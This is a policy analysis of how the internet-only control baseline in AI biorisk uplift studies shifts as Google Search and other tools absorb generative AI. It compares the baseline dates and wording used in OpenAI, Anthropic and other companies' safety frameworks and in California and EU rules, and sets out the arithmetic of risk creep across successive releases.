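# How the no-AI baseline drifts as search engines and tools absorb AI

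## What a no-AI baseline is and why it changes

A no-AI baseline is how well people perform a task without help from generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT that produces text, code or images on request. AI companies and outside researchers measure it to judge whether a new AI system makes dangerous work easier, most often work on biological weapons. They need the comparison because much information about such weapons was public long before chatbots existed. A model adds little danger if it only repeats what a person could find in an afternoon of searching, but it may add a lot if it helps a novice do what searching alone would not.

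For most of the short history of these tests, "without AI" has meant "with the internet". Internet access without AI is now hard to arrange, because Google shows AI-written answers on its results pages and offers a chatbot from the search box. A participant told to use only the web may therefore get AI help that the researchers didn't intend.

### How an uplift study works

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. To measure it, researchers randomly divide participants into two groups and give both the same task. The treatment group gets the AI system under test, normally alongside the internet. The control group does not get that system. An internet-only control group may use web search and websites but no AI chatbots. Graders then score the answers, ideally without knowing which group each one came from.

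Suppose the treatment group averages 60 points out of 100 and the control group averages 45, so the uplift is 15 points. Random assignment justifies attributing those 15 points to the AI. With enough participants, the two groups should be about equally clever, experienced and motivated, which leaves the AI system as the only difference between them.

The result depends as much on the 45 as on the 60. The 45 reflects a baseline, the set of tools and information that researchers assume are available without the system they are judging. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, cites a definition of uplift studies that uses "status quo tools (e.g. internet search)" as the comparison. The definition doesn't specify a date, and the status quo in 2026 differs from that in 2023.

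### The early studies and their internet

Two studies from January 2024 set the pattern. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at the US research institute RAND in which researchers played attackers and wrote plans for a fictional biological attack. The twelve main teams had three people each, with seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member. Four teams had only the internet. The other eight also had one of two large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) from summer 2023. Specialists in biology and security scored the plans from 1 to 9. The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the internet-only teams 3.52, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64).

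A baseline drawn from four control teams is unreliable, though. Their scores ran from 2.99 to 4.32, a spread about six times the gap between the two conditions. Mouton and colleagues thought that a team's make-up probably mattered more than its access to a model.

The second, larger study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on questions covering five stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions. GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and by 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and OpenAI concluded that the model gave "at most a mild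 uplift".

In both studies the internet seemed a clean comparison, since AI and the web were still mostly separate. In summer 2023, one RAND team found its model so unhelpful that it "defaulted to using Google instead", which at the time meant switching to a different kind of tool. OpenAI did see that the two were starting to overlap. It told control participants that any use of generative AI would disqualify them, including Google's chatbot Bard and an experimental version of Google Search with AI answers. A proctor watched the biologists' screens. The rule was workable because participants had to seek out AI to break it, although around half of the students used language models every day outside the study and had to stop for a few hours.

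Later studies kept the convention. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the company's Claude 4 models scored much higher than a control group with "basic internet resources". Anthropic chose that control because it thought AI should be compared with the most easily accessible alternative, which it took to be the internet. By 2025 a free chatbot from another company was arguably just as accessible.

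### How AI entered ordinary search

Search engines used machine learning to rank pages long before 2022. The relevant change is that they began to write answers, and then to show them to people who had not asked for them.

- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website, separate from any search engine.
- February 2023: Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, at first behind a waiting list.
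- May 2023: Google launched the Search Generative Experience, the experiment that OpenAI's control group had to avoid. According to Search Engine Land, a trade publication, users had to opt in.
- March 2024: Google began testing the AI answers on some users outside the experiment.
- May 2024: Google started rolling the answers out in the United States under the name AI Overviews. Reid (2024), in *Generative AI in Search*, the company's announcement, used the subtitle "Let Google do the searching for you".
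- Spring 2025: Google introduced AI Mode. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining AI Mode*, describes it as a part of Google Search where a model splits a question into many smaller searches, writes one answer with links and takes follow-up questions.
- May 2026: Google redesigned the search box around AI and let users move straight from an AI Overview into a conversation in AI Mode.

The most important change for anyone running a study came in spring 2024, when Google began showing AI answers by default on some searches in the United States. Before then, control participants didn't see AI answers on Google unless they took special steps to get them. After that, researchers had to act to keep US participants from seeing them.

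Google's May 2026 redesign went further. In *A new era for AI Search*, which PPC Land (2026) dates to 19 May, Google said AI Mode had more than one billion monthly users a year after its debut. It also promised that Search would build simulations and other interactive tools on request, for free, starting that summer. Users would still get a range of ordinary results. Time (2026) likened the new layout to ChatGPT's.

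Google kept adjusting its search page through the second half of the year. *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* (Kerns, 2026) reports that in August some AI Overviews began to open at full length on desktop computers, with a box for follow-up questions that leads into AI Mode. In late November, the AI Mode button on Google's home page became a switch between ordinary search and AI Mode (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like*). Most searches still happen outside AI Mode, which accounted for 6.8% of searches in October, according to data from the analytics firm Similarweb (Goodwin, 2026, *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*). But that figure leaves out the AI Overviews shown in ordinary searches.

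The AI model behind a search page also changes while the page keeps its name. On 12 November 2026, Google made a new model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the default in AI Mode for all users and began using it for the hardest AI Overview questions (Southern, 2026, *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*). A study that ran across that date would have had a different baseline before and after the change, even though its written protocol stayed the same. The upgraded Search can also find sources that a user's normal searches would miss, according to Sood (2026) in *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers and better visuals*.

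In the early studies, a good part of the work in an internet-only condition was choosing search terms, finding the right pages and combining the information. OpenAI noticed that participants with GPT-4 opened fewer web pages per question, because the model did some of this work. Search engines can now do some of it for the control group too.

Free chatbots have spread alongside search. Google's chief executive said the company's Gemini app had reached one billion users by October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). An internet-only study forbids such apps, but a full account of what people can use today should include them.

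### Three results and the differences between them

Three symbols keep the comparisons apart. T is the average result of people who have the AI system under test. C0 is the result with the tools of a fixed date, such as the internet of 2023. Ct is the result with everything available today, including other AI systems. Three differences follow:

- T − C0 is the uplift over the fixed date.
- T − Ct is the uplift over today.
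- Ct − C0 is the drift, the change over time in what people can do with the baseline tools.

The first difference is always the sum of the other two: T − C0 = (T − Ct) + (Ct − C0).

In an invented example scored out of 100, people with the tools of the fixed date average 30, people with all of today's tools average 55, and people with the new model average 60. The model's uplift is 30 points over the fixed date and 5 points over today, and the 25-point difference is drift. As a ratio, the model doubles performance on the first comparison and improves it by about 9% on the second, although the model, the task and the graders are the same in both. A small T − Ct can therefore mean either that the model is weak or that people already have something nearly as strong.

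The baseline drifts partly because of AI summaries and free chatbots, and partly because of other changes that make a task easier over time, such as clearer instructional videos, better published protocols and cheaper equipment. Anthropic points to the falling cost of making DNA, standard kits of laboratory chemicals and easier access to basic machines. OpenAI warned in 2024 that wider access to cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments for remote customers, could change the risk considerably. Non-AI changes can also make a task harder. If suppliers screen DNA orders more strictly, people with the same knowledge may get less far.

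The size of the non-AI part depends on the task. Cheaper equipment does little to improve the score of a written plan but may help someone at a laboratory bench a lot. The starting level is also hard to guess. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory trial in which eight people carried out basic procedures, and everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. The trial was too small to show much about uplift, but the result is a reason to measure a baseline rather than assume it is low.

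To separate the two parts of drift, researchers also need a current AI-free baseline, which includes everything available today except what generative AI provides. If people in that condition score 35, then 5 of the 25 points of drift come from non-AI improvements and 20 from AI. This division is a little arbitrary, because an AI summary is worth more when there are better pages to summarise, and any such joint gain is counted here as AI drift. An internet-only group that uses search with its default settings falls between the AI-free condition and the full set of today's tools, because its members get AI answers from the search page but are not allowed to open a chatbot. Suppose they score 45, like the control group in the first example.

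| What the comparison group has | Its score | Uplift of a model that brings people to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of the fixed date (C0) | 30 | 30 |
| Today's tools without generative AI | 35 | 25 |
| Today's web search, chatbots forbidden | 45 | 15 |
| All of today's tools, including other AI (Ct) | 55 | 5 |

In the first row, the treatment group in a study run today has the model and also today's videos, protocols and prices. Subtracting an old control score from its result attributes the improvements in those resources to the model as well. In the example, the group would have gained 5 of the 30 points even without chatbots.

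### What the control group had, and which world counts

A researcher who copies the instructions of a 2023 study without further precautions gets the 15 in the third row. This figure matches neither the uplift over the fixed-date baseline nor the uplift over today's baseline, and it conflates two separate questions.

Researchers can check what AI help the control group actually had by looking at which search pages participants saw, whether AI answers appeared on them, and whether anyone opened a chatbot despite the rules. AI help that control participants were not meant to have is called contamination, and it lowers the measured uplift.

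The other question is which world a threshold should refer to, which is a choice that browser records can't settle. A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop, and the developer's wording may or may not name a date. C0 is the right baseline for someone who wants to know how much AI as a whole has changed the danger since 2023, while someone deciding what the release of one more model would add needs Ct.

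The answer to the second question determines what counts as an error in the first. If a developer's threshold refers to the fixed date, the AI answers in the control group's search results are contamination, and the measured uplift of 15 points is half the true uplift of 30. If the threshold refers to today's tools, the control group had too little AI, because its members could not use the free chatbots that everyone else has, and the measured uplift is three times the true uplift of 5. Blocking every AI feature would raise the measured uplift to 25 points, which is close to the right figure for the first developer but even further from the right figure for the second.

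## Finding out which baseline a threshold uses

An assessor should start with the threshold's exact wording, because whoever wrote it has in principle already chosen a baseline. Developers often put the baseline in an appendix or footnote, and several use different baselines for different questions in the same document. The baseline may be tied to a fixed date, to today's tools, or to today's tools without generative AI. Some documents don't specify one.

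### OpenAI and the tools of 2021

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, attaches safeguards to two levels of capability, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices enough "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to create known threats. OpenAI measures that assistance "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", which is T − C0 in the earlier notation, with C0 set in 2021. Because C0 is fixed, a rival's release in 2026 cannot bring a model back under the threshold.

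The date applies only to that level in that field. OpenAI gives no baseline for the Critical threshold in biology, which covers models that can help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or that can complete the whole process without a person. For AI that speeds up AI research, the High threshold refers to researchers' "2024 baseline". The High threshold for cyberattacks refers to "existing bottlenecks" without giving a year.

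The year 2021 also appears in an earlier passage, on how OpenAI decides which risks to track. There, OpenAI asks whether a harm is "net new", meaning that nobody can currently bring it about with existing tools "but without access to frontier AI". That passage gives 2021 only as an example of when the tools might date from and explicitly excludes frontier AI, whereas the High threshold makes 2021 part of the rule and omits the exclusion. It seems reasonable to interpret the threshold in light of the earlier passage, but OpenAI did not connect the two.

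The threshold also lacks a success rate. A critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it could refer to 0.01% of novices or to all of them. This ambiguity affects the baseline as much as the model. For example, if 2% of novices would succeed with the tools of 2021 and 4% succeed with the model, the model has doubled the success rate, but 96% of novices still fail.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) presented it as an account of how its practices fit new legal requirements, and said the older framework remained the foundation. The new document sorts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities into three tiers. Tier 2 repeats the 2021 wording. Tier 1 includes models that offer "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", but doesn't give a year for that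 comparison.

An undated reference to search engines most naturally means search engines at the time of the assessment. On that reading, one model can fit both tiers. In the invented scores used earlier, people score 30 with the tools of the fixed date and 45 with today's web search. A new model that raises their score to 47 beats search by 2 points, which looks like Tier 1, and beats the old tools by 17, which may well be Tier 2. The overlap widens whenever Google puts a stronger model behind its search page. Eventually the search engine might itself meet the Tier 2 description, and a new model that only matched it would still fit Tier 1.

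The conflict goes away if "search engines" means those of 2021, but few readers would guess that. It is safer to apply the higher tier whenever a model fits both, which matches OpenAI's stated practice of treating a model as over a threshold when the company can't rule that out. Either way, an assessor can't rule out Tier 2 by showing that a model adds little to Google.

One of OpenAI's illustrations of Tier 2 could lead readers to make that mistake. It describes information that a non-specialist would struggle to get "via open internet or manuals", again without a date. As AI answers make such information easier to find, fewer model outputs will match the illustration even though the tier's definition hasn't changed, so the definition should take precedence.

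This wording may change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the existing thresholds when it placed Astra at Critical, according to its *Path to Astra*. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework to codify new training practices. A study that relies on the 2021 baseline should therefore cite the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework by date.

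### Anthropic and two meanings of 2023

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, requires stronger safeguards once a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use such weapons. The main text summarizes the threshold without a baseline, but in an appendix Anthropic compares what attackers could do with full access to the model against what they could do with "2023-level online resources". The attackers have money and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge at the start. In a footnote, Anthropic concedes that the comparison is hard to make in practice and says its purpose is to measure risk relative to the world of 2023.

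The same policy sets a separate comparison for the safeguards. Anthropic had to show, by having testers attack the system, that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to keep extracting information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools", which presumably means tools available at the time of the test. An assessor in 2025 therefore needed the 2023 baseline to judge whether the model was dangerous enough to need safeguards, and the current baseline to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. As other companies' models improve, the same safeguards pass the test more easily.

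Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons still depends on whether a model could significantly help people with basic training, but it no longer mentions 2023. That year now appears in a separate threshold for novel weapons, which a model crosses if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote gives a world limited to "the best AI models as of 2023" as an example of what "otherwise" means.

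So the date, which used to apply to the threshold for novices and known weapons, now applies to the one for expert teams and new weapons. The comparison has changed too. The world described in the footnote clearly includes AI, whereas it was unclear whether "2023-level online resources" did.

For known weapons, an assessor in 2026 has no baseline date to apply. The old meaning may still hold, since the rest of the threshold is worded much as before, or Anthropic may have dropped the baseline on purpose in what it called a comprehensive rewrite. I expect the ambiguity to make little difference for now, to the extent that Anthropic keeps its promise to maintain or improve its existing protections against this threat. It matters more to outsiders who want to compare Anthropic's results over time.

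The version number matters for the same reason. Anthropic's dated list (2026) shows that version 3.3 revised the novel-weapons threshold in May, only three months after the rewrite.

### Companies that compare with existing tools

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) surveys the practices of the Forum's members, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It distinguishes historical standards, fixed at a time such as 2023, from assessments of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what is already possible. It gives Anthropic's 2023 baseline as the example of a fixed standard for the stage before safeguards.

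Microsoft, Amazon and Meta compare a model with what already exists. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft considers the uplift a model may give over currently available tools and information, including open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Microsoft's baseline is therefore current and includes AI. Amazon looks for a material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools". This phrase does not mention AI, but a free chatbot is an existing tool on any ordinary reading.

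Meta asks whether a model makes "net new" outcomes possible compared with existing tools, which include other frontier models. OpenAI also has a "net new" criterion, and acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria, including this one. But OpenAI compares a model against what people could do without frontier AI. If a rival's chatbot already lets people do something dangerous, that outcome is still net new under OpenAI's criterion but not under Meta's.

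The Forum reports no dated capability baseline for Google. It describes only provisions that let Google take other developers into account when choosing protections.

These four accounts are second-hand, and the Frontier Model Forum's descriptions of OpenAI and Anthropic are slightly inaccurate. The Forum writes that OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if it can "rigorously confirm" that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. In OpenAI's own text, the company must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it need only "assess" the effect on overall risk. The Forum also says Anthropic promises to keep "more conservative safeguards" than such a rival, but that promise does not appear in the corresponding footnote of version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework. Google has since updated its framework to version 3.1, dated April 2026.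 Anyone bound by one of these four frameworks should consult the current original rather than a summary from 2025.

### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. OpenAI's framework under the act is its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI, rather than the legislature, chose 2021 as a baseline, but the duty to comply gives that choice some legal weight.

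The act's definition of catastrophic risk contains its own baseline, which is close to a current AI-free one. The definition excludes risk from information that a model outputs if the public can get substantially similar information from a source "other than a foundation model". The act defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The exclusion has no cutoff date, so a web page published last week can count.

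An AI summary on a results page probably doesn't count as a source other than a foundation model, because the Gemini models behind Google's AI Overviews easily fit the definition of one. Information that appears only in an Overview is therefore available only from a foundation model. If the Overview links to a human-written page with much the same content, that page counts as a source and the exclusion applies.

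A web page that someone produced with a chatbot is a harder case, because "source" could mean either where a reader finds the information or where it originated. Under the first reading, the page qualifies because a website is not a model, so the baseline could rise as people post model output online, including output from the model under assessment. The second reading would exclude the page, which better fits the apparent purpose of the exclusion, but an assessor would need to know who or what wrote each page, and that is often impossible.

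Even where the exclusion applies, it covers information and not performance. A model may combine facts from twenty public papers into advice for one person's problem. That advice arguably was not accessible before in a similar form, even though every fact in it was. Showing that all the facts are on the web therefore does not settle whether the model gives uplift.

Europe's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 calls for the developers who sign it to set their own measurable risk tiers. It describes the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as significantly lower barriers for malicious actors, or a significantly greater impact. OpenAI uses nearly the same words in the document it wrote to satisfy the Code. The description doesn't specify what time or situation the barriers should be compared with, so the developer has to supply the baseline, as OpenAI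 does with 2021.

The table lists the main provisions for chemical and biological risks. For Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, the date is that of the Forum's survey.

| Document and date | Provision | Compared with | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Which risks to track | Existing tools, "e.g." of 2021, without frontier AI | Without frontier AI; date only an example |
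| Same | High | Tools available in 2021 | Fixed date |
| Same | Critical | Nothing stated | None |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Tier 1 | Public information or search engines | Undated, probably today's |
| Same | Tier 2 | Tools available in 2021 | Fixed date |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | Help to people with basic training | Online resources of 2023 | Fixed date |
| Same | Test of safeguards | Other available tools | Today's tools |
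| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Known weapons | Nothing stated | None |
| Same | Novel weapons | World with the best AI of 2023, as an example | Fixed date, AI included |
| Microsoft, June 2025 | Capability uplift | Current tools, including open-weights models | Today's tools |
| Amazon, June 2025 | Capability uplift | Public research or existing tools | Today's tools |
| Meta, June 2025 | "Net new" outcomes | Existing tools, including frontier models | Today's tools |
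| Google, June 2025 | Level of security | Other widely available models | Today's tools |
| California's act, September 2025 | What counts as catastrophic risk | Public sources other than foundation models | Today's without AI, for information only |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Description of the risk | Nothing stated | None |

### When a rival releases a similar model

Even if a threshold sets its baseline at a fixed date, today's tools can still affect the final decision. Several developers have reserved the right to relax their safeguard requirements if a competitor releases a comparable model without those safeguards.

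In the invented scores, suppose a developer requires safeguards for any model with an uplift of 20 points over the fixed-date baseline. Its new model brings people from 30 to 60, so it crosses the threshold. Then a rival releases an unprotected model that brings anyone to 55. The uplift over the fixed-date baseline is still 30, so the new model still crosses the threshold. But if the developer now dropped its safeguards, people could gain only 5 points, from 55 to 60. A rival-release clause lets the developer consider those 5 points when it chooses how much protection to apply, so it tests the threshold with T − C0 but can choose safeguards using T − Ct.

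OpenAI allows this only after it has rigorously confirmed the rival's release. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's and share information to prove it. The condition about overall risk uses the current baseline, because the risk OpenAI compares against already includes the rival's model. Those 5 points could also understate the effect, for instance if OpenAI's model would reach far more people than the rival's.

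OpenAI's ordinary procedure also takes the current baseline into account, even when no one invokes the special clause. When the company's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, the evidence includes "the baseline risk from other deployments", drawn from a review of other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critic who asked about the number of novices still approved of the clause. The critic did not trust OpenAI to stay stricter than its rival, but thought a public promise with supporting evidence was better than the alternative, and that the clause might make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

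Anthropic's clause, a footnote in version 2.2, was easier to trigger because it applied even if a rival was only "on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent measures. In that case Anthropic might lower its required safeguards, reasoning that it would add little to the risk. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

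The 2026 policy replaces the footnote with a procedure. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that analyses the absolute risk remaining from each threat after safeguards. If it finds the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because other developers' systems pose much of that risk anyway, it must explain how its models and protections compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. When that reason plays a major part in the decision, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can approve the report only if the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, agree.

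Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk even though its marginal contribution is small. If it does so, readers will see both sides of the calculation, not only the difference T − Ct. Competitors can raise Anthropic's standards as well as lower them. For models capable enough to automate AI research, Anthropic says that if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and will delay its own work until it can do so.

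Under Google's provision, as the Frontier Model Forum quotes it, Google may adjust its security level if a model has no "capabilities meaningfully different from other widely available models" and those models have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks. The provision does not depend on whether a rival lacks safeguards. The absence of demonstrated harm is weak evidence of safety if misuse would be rare or slow to come to light.

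An uplift study may need more than one control group. Comparing a model with the tools available in 2021 or 2023 can show that it crosses a threshold whose baseline is fixed at that year. To support a claim that the model adds little to the risk from a rival's release, the study also needs a comparison group that uses the rival's model.

### What "2021" and "2023" leave open

AI tools were available in both years. In 2021, developers could already use GPT-3, a large language model OpenAI had released in 2020, and scientists could use AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. By the end of 2023, the public had ChatGPT, GPT-4 and a chatbot in Bing.

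Read literally, OpenAI's "tools available in 2021" include both GPT-3 and AlphaFold. The "net new" criterion would exclude at least GPT-3, which was frontier AI at the time. It is unclear whether it would also exclude AlphaFold, which is a specialised scientific tool, because the framework elsewhere uses "frontier" mainly for general models. Including these tools in the baseline may make little difference to the High threshold, because GPT-3 gave poor technical advice and a protein predictor is of limited use to a novice trying to create a known threat. It could matter more for experts who design new threats, but OpenAI gives no baseline for that level.

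An assessor could take "2023-level online resources" to mean websites and ordinary search, or everything online that year, including GPT-4. Anthropic's stated aim of measuring against the world in 2023 supports the broader meaning, and the 2026 footnote explicitly uses it for novel weapons. But the control group in the company's own 2025 trials had basic internet resources, which is closer to the narrower meaning.

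For written plans, the two meanings may differ little, since neither the RAND exercise nor OpenAI's study detected more than a mild benefit from 2023 models. But both studies could have missed a moderate effect, and neither shows how much a 2023 chatbot would have helped someone doing laboratory work.

Giving only a year also leaves the baseline unclear, because the available tools can change within that year. A baseline from January 2023 would include neither GPT-4, which came out in March, nor Google's experimental AI answers. A 2021 baseline would include AlphaFold's public code only if it were set after the code's release in July. The date may also cover different things in different texts. OpenAI's applies to "tools", which could include laboratory equipment and services as well as software. Anthropic's applies to "online resources", which covers what people could read and use on the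 web in 2023 but leaves unclear whether the attackers' money buys materials at 2023 prices or today's.

Before recruiting participants, a researcher who works to one of these thresholds has to define whatever the developer left out. For Anthropic's 2025 wording, the baseline might be websites and search as they stood on 31 December 2023, with only the free chatbots available then, and with today's laboratory supplies in both groups. Another researcher could defend using 1 January 2023 and no chatbots. Both studies would report uplift over 2023, but readers could not compare the results without seeing the definitions.

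## Choosing between a fixed date and today's tools

A developer can choose its baseline when it writes or revises a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum criticizes both static historical standards, which are fixed at a date, and marginal risk assessments, where the baseline rises with each new tool. It calls the choice between them an open question. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* draws much the same distinction. Its term "pre-AI" is a little misleading, because the paper's example of such a baseline is the technology of 2023, which already included ChatGPT.

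### Risk creep

The main argument for a fixed date is that it exposes risk creep, in which small increases in risk add up to a large one without any single increase crossing a threshold. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a dangerous task with the tools available on the fixed date. Five AI models then come out one after another, and each multiplies the success rate by 1.2 compared with the tools available just before it. The threshold requires safeguards for any model that multiplies the success rate by 1.5 or more. The table shows the results if all five models come out without safeguards.

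| Model | Success rate | Multiple of today's tools | Multiple of the fixed date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0% | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| Second | 14.4% | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| Third | 17.3% | 1.2 | 1.73 |
| Fourth | 20.7% | 1.2 | 2.07 |
| Fifth | 24.9% | 1.2 | 2.49 |

No model crosses the threshold when compared with today's tools. Each assessment is correct, but the success rate still ends at 2.49 times its starting level. If the baseline is the fixed date instead, the third model crosses the threshold at 1.73 times the starting level, and its developer has to add safeguards.

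Smaller improvements only delay crossing the fixed-date threshold. If each model multiplied the success rate by 1.05, the ninth would cross it, but none would ever cross the threshold based on today's tools. A developer could exploit this by splitting a large improvement into several releases. A single model that raised the success rate from 10% to 24.9% would cross both thresholds, but the same improvement spread over five releases would cross only the fixed-date one.

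Stating the threshold in percentage points helps a little. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using absolute rather than relative increases in risk, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. In the example, the first model adds 2 points and the fifth adds 4.1, although the ratio is the same. A threshold of 5 points over today's tools would not be crossed until the seventh model, which brings the success rate to 36%.

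A study can also miss small steps. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly 3,800 people in each group. For the full rise from 10% to 24.9%, they need only about 100 per group. A developer that compares each new model with the previous one in a study of ordinary size will probably find no significant difference, and could easily find none five times in a row. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests a stricter test, in which the upper end of the confidence interval for the uplift must be below the threshold. Under that test, a model can't pass merely because the study was small and its results imprecise.

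The example works only if people can misuse every model. If a model's safeguards hold, its release gives attackers little and today's baseline barely moves. Risk creep therefore comes mainly from open-weights models and from hosted models with weak protections. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe risk creep as a possible result of shifting baselines, not a measured trend. They still think it deserves attention, and they list as an open problem how to measure risk in a way that captures its accumulation across the industry.

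A fixed date also stops a developer from raising the baseline with its own releases. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that if the baseline is today's tools, it is unclear whether a company's own systems should count. Excluding them would partly solve this. A company that released all five models would then have to compare each with the original 10%, and would cross the threshold at the third. But if two companies took turns, each could use the other's latest model as its baseline, and every step would again be an increase by a factor of 1.2.

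### Objections to a fixed date

A fixed-date baseline does not show how much withholding a new model would prevent. If the first four models are already out, withholding the fifth keeps the success rate at 20.7% instead of 24.9%, a difference of 4.2 points. Attributing the full 14.9-point rise from the 10% baseline to the fifth model would overstate its effect more than threefold.

That is a good reason not to use a fixed date as a forecast, but a threshold also assigns responsibility. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) from the Centre for the Governance of AI, offers an analogy with asbestos. A worker has spent time at five mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can say that its own precautions would not have saved the worker, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of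 them liable. By contrast, under Meta's framework, which the brief quotes, a model meets the critical threshold only if the harm "would not occur without this particular model". If two models are each enough to cause the harm, neither meets the threshold.

Using a fixed date also counts progress unrelated to AI as uplift from the model. The Frontier Model Forum objects that threats change over time for other reasons. In the invented scores used earlier, 5 of the 30 points of uplift came from better videos, better protocols and lower prices. A defender of the fixed date could answer that such progress makes the model more dangerous, because advice on how to use materials matters more once the materials are cheap.

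A fixed date can also understate a model's effect, and that error is harder to defend. Suppose stricter screening of DNA orders has cut the score of people without AI from 30 to 20 since the fixed date, and a new model brings people to 45. The model adds 25 points to what people can now do without it, but the uplift over the fixed date is only 15 because the stricter screening offsets the other 10.

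The objection that has changed company policy most is about fairness to careful developers. Anthropic gave it as the reason for rewriting its policy in 2026. The earlier policy committed the company to reduce the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the least protected systems would determine how fast the field moved, and the more careful companies could no longer do safety research. It says this has not happened yet. Williams and Freund largely accept the argument in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but they worry that dropping the implied promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

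But the burden comes from what a developer must do when a model reaches a threshold, and a company can change those obligations without changing the baseline year. It could report that a model doubles success compared with 2023 and still consider its rivals when deciding how to respond. The obligations do affect how honestly a company applies the baseline, and a fixed date does not prevent lenient testing. Williams and Freund explain that reaching a higher threshold under Anthropic's old policy could have triggered very costly measures or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one.

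Eventually every new model crosses a fixed-date threshold, and a warning based on it is then of little use to someone choosing between them. In the example, every model after the second crosses it. The developer can fix this by adding higher levels measured from the same date. With levels at 1.5, 3 and 6 times the original success rate, the first models to cross them would be the third, seventh and tenth.

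The other fix, choosing a later date, is open to abuse. The blogger thezvi made this complaint in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* about the 2024 baseline in OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Thezvi thought that with a 2021 baseline, OpenAI would already have been very close to the threshold in spring 2025. Each change of date also leaves out the increase up to that point. In the example, a developer that moved its date forward after every second model would never record more than 1.44, so its fixed date would allow almost as much creep as a current baseline. Requiring developers to publish results for the old date whenever they change it would make this visible.

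### The effect of a single release

Someone deciding about one release needs the comparison with today's tools, because it shows what that release would change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends this comparison for open-weights models, because a model that only repeats capabilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere adds minimal risk. The framework therefore bases the level of scrutiny on how a model compares with the best closed models. Releases that exceed them get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while those well below them need only simplified evaluation and self-governance.

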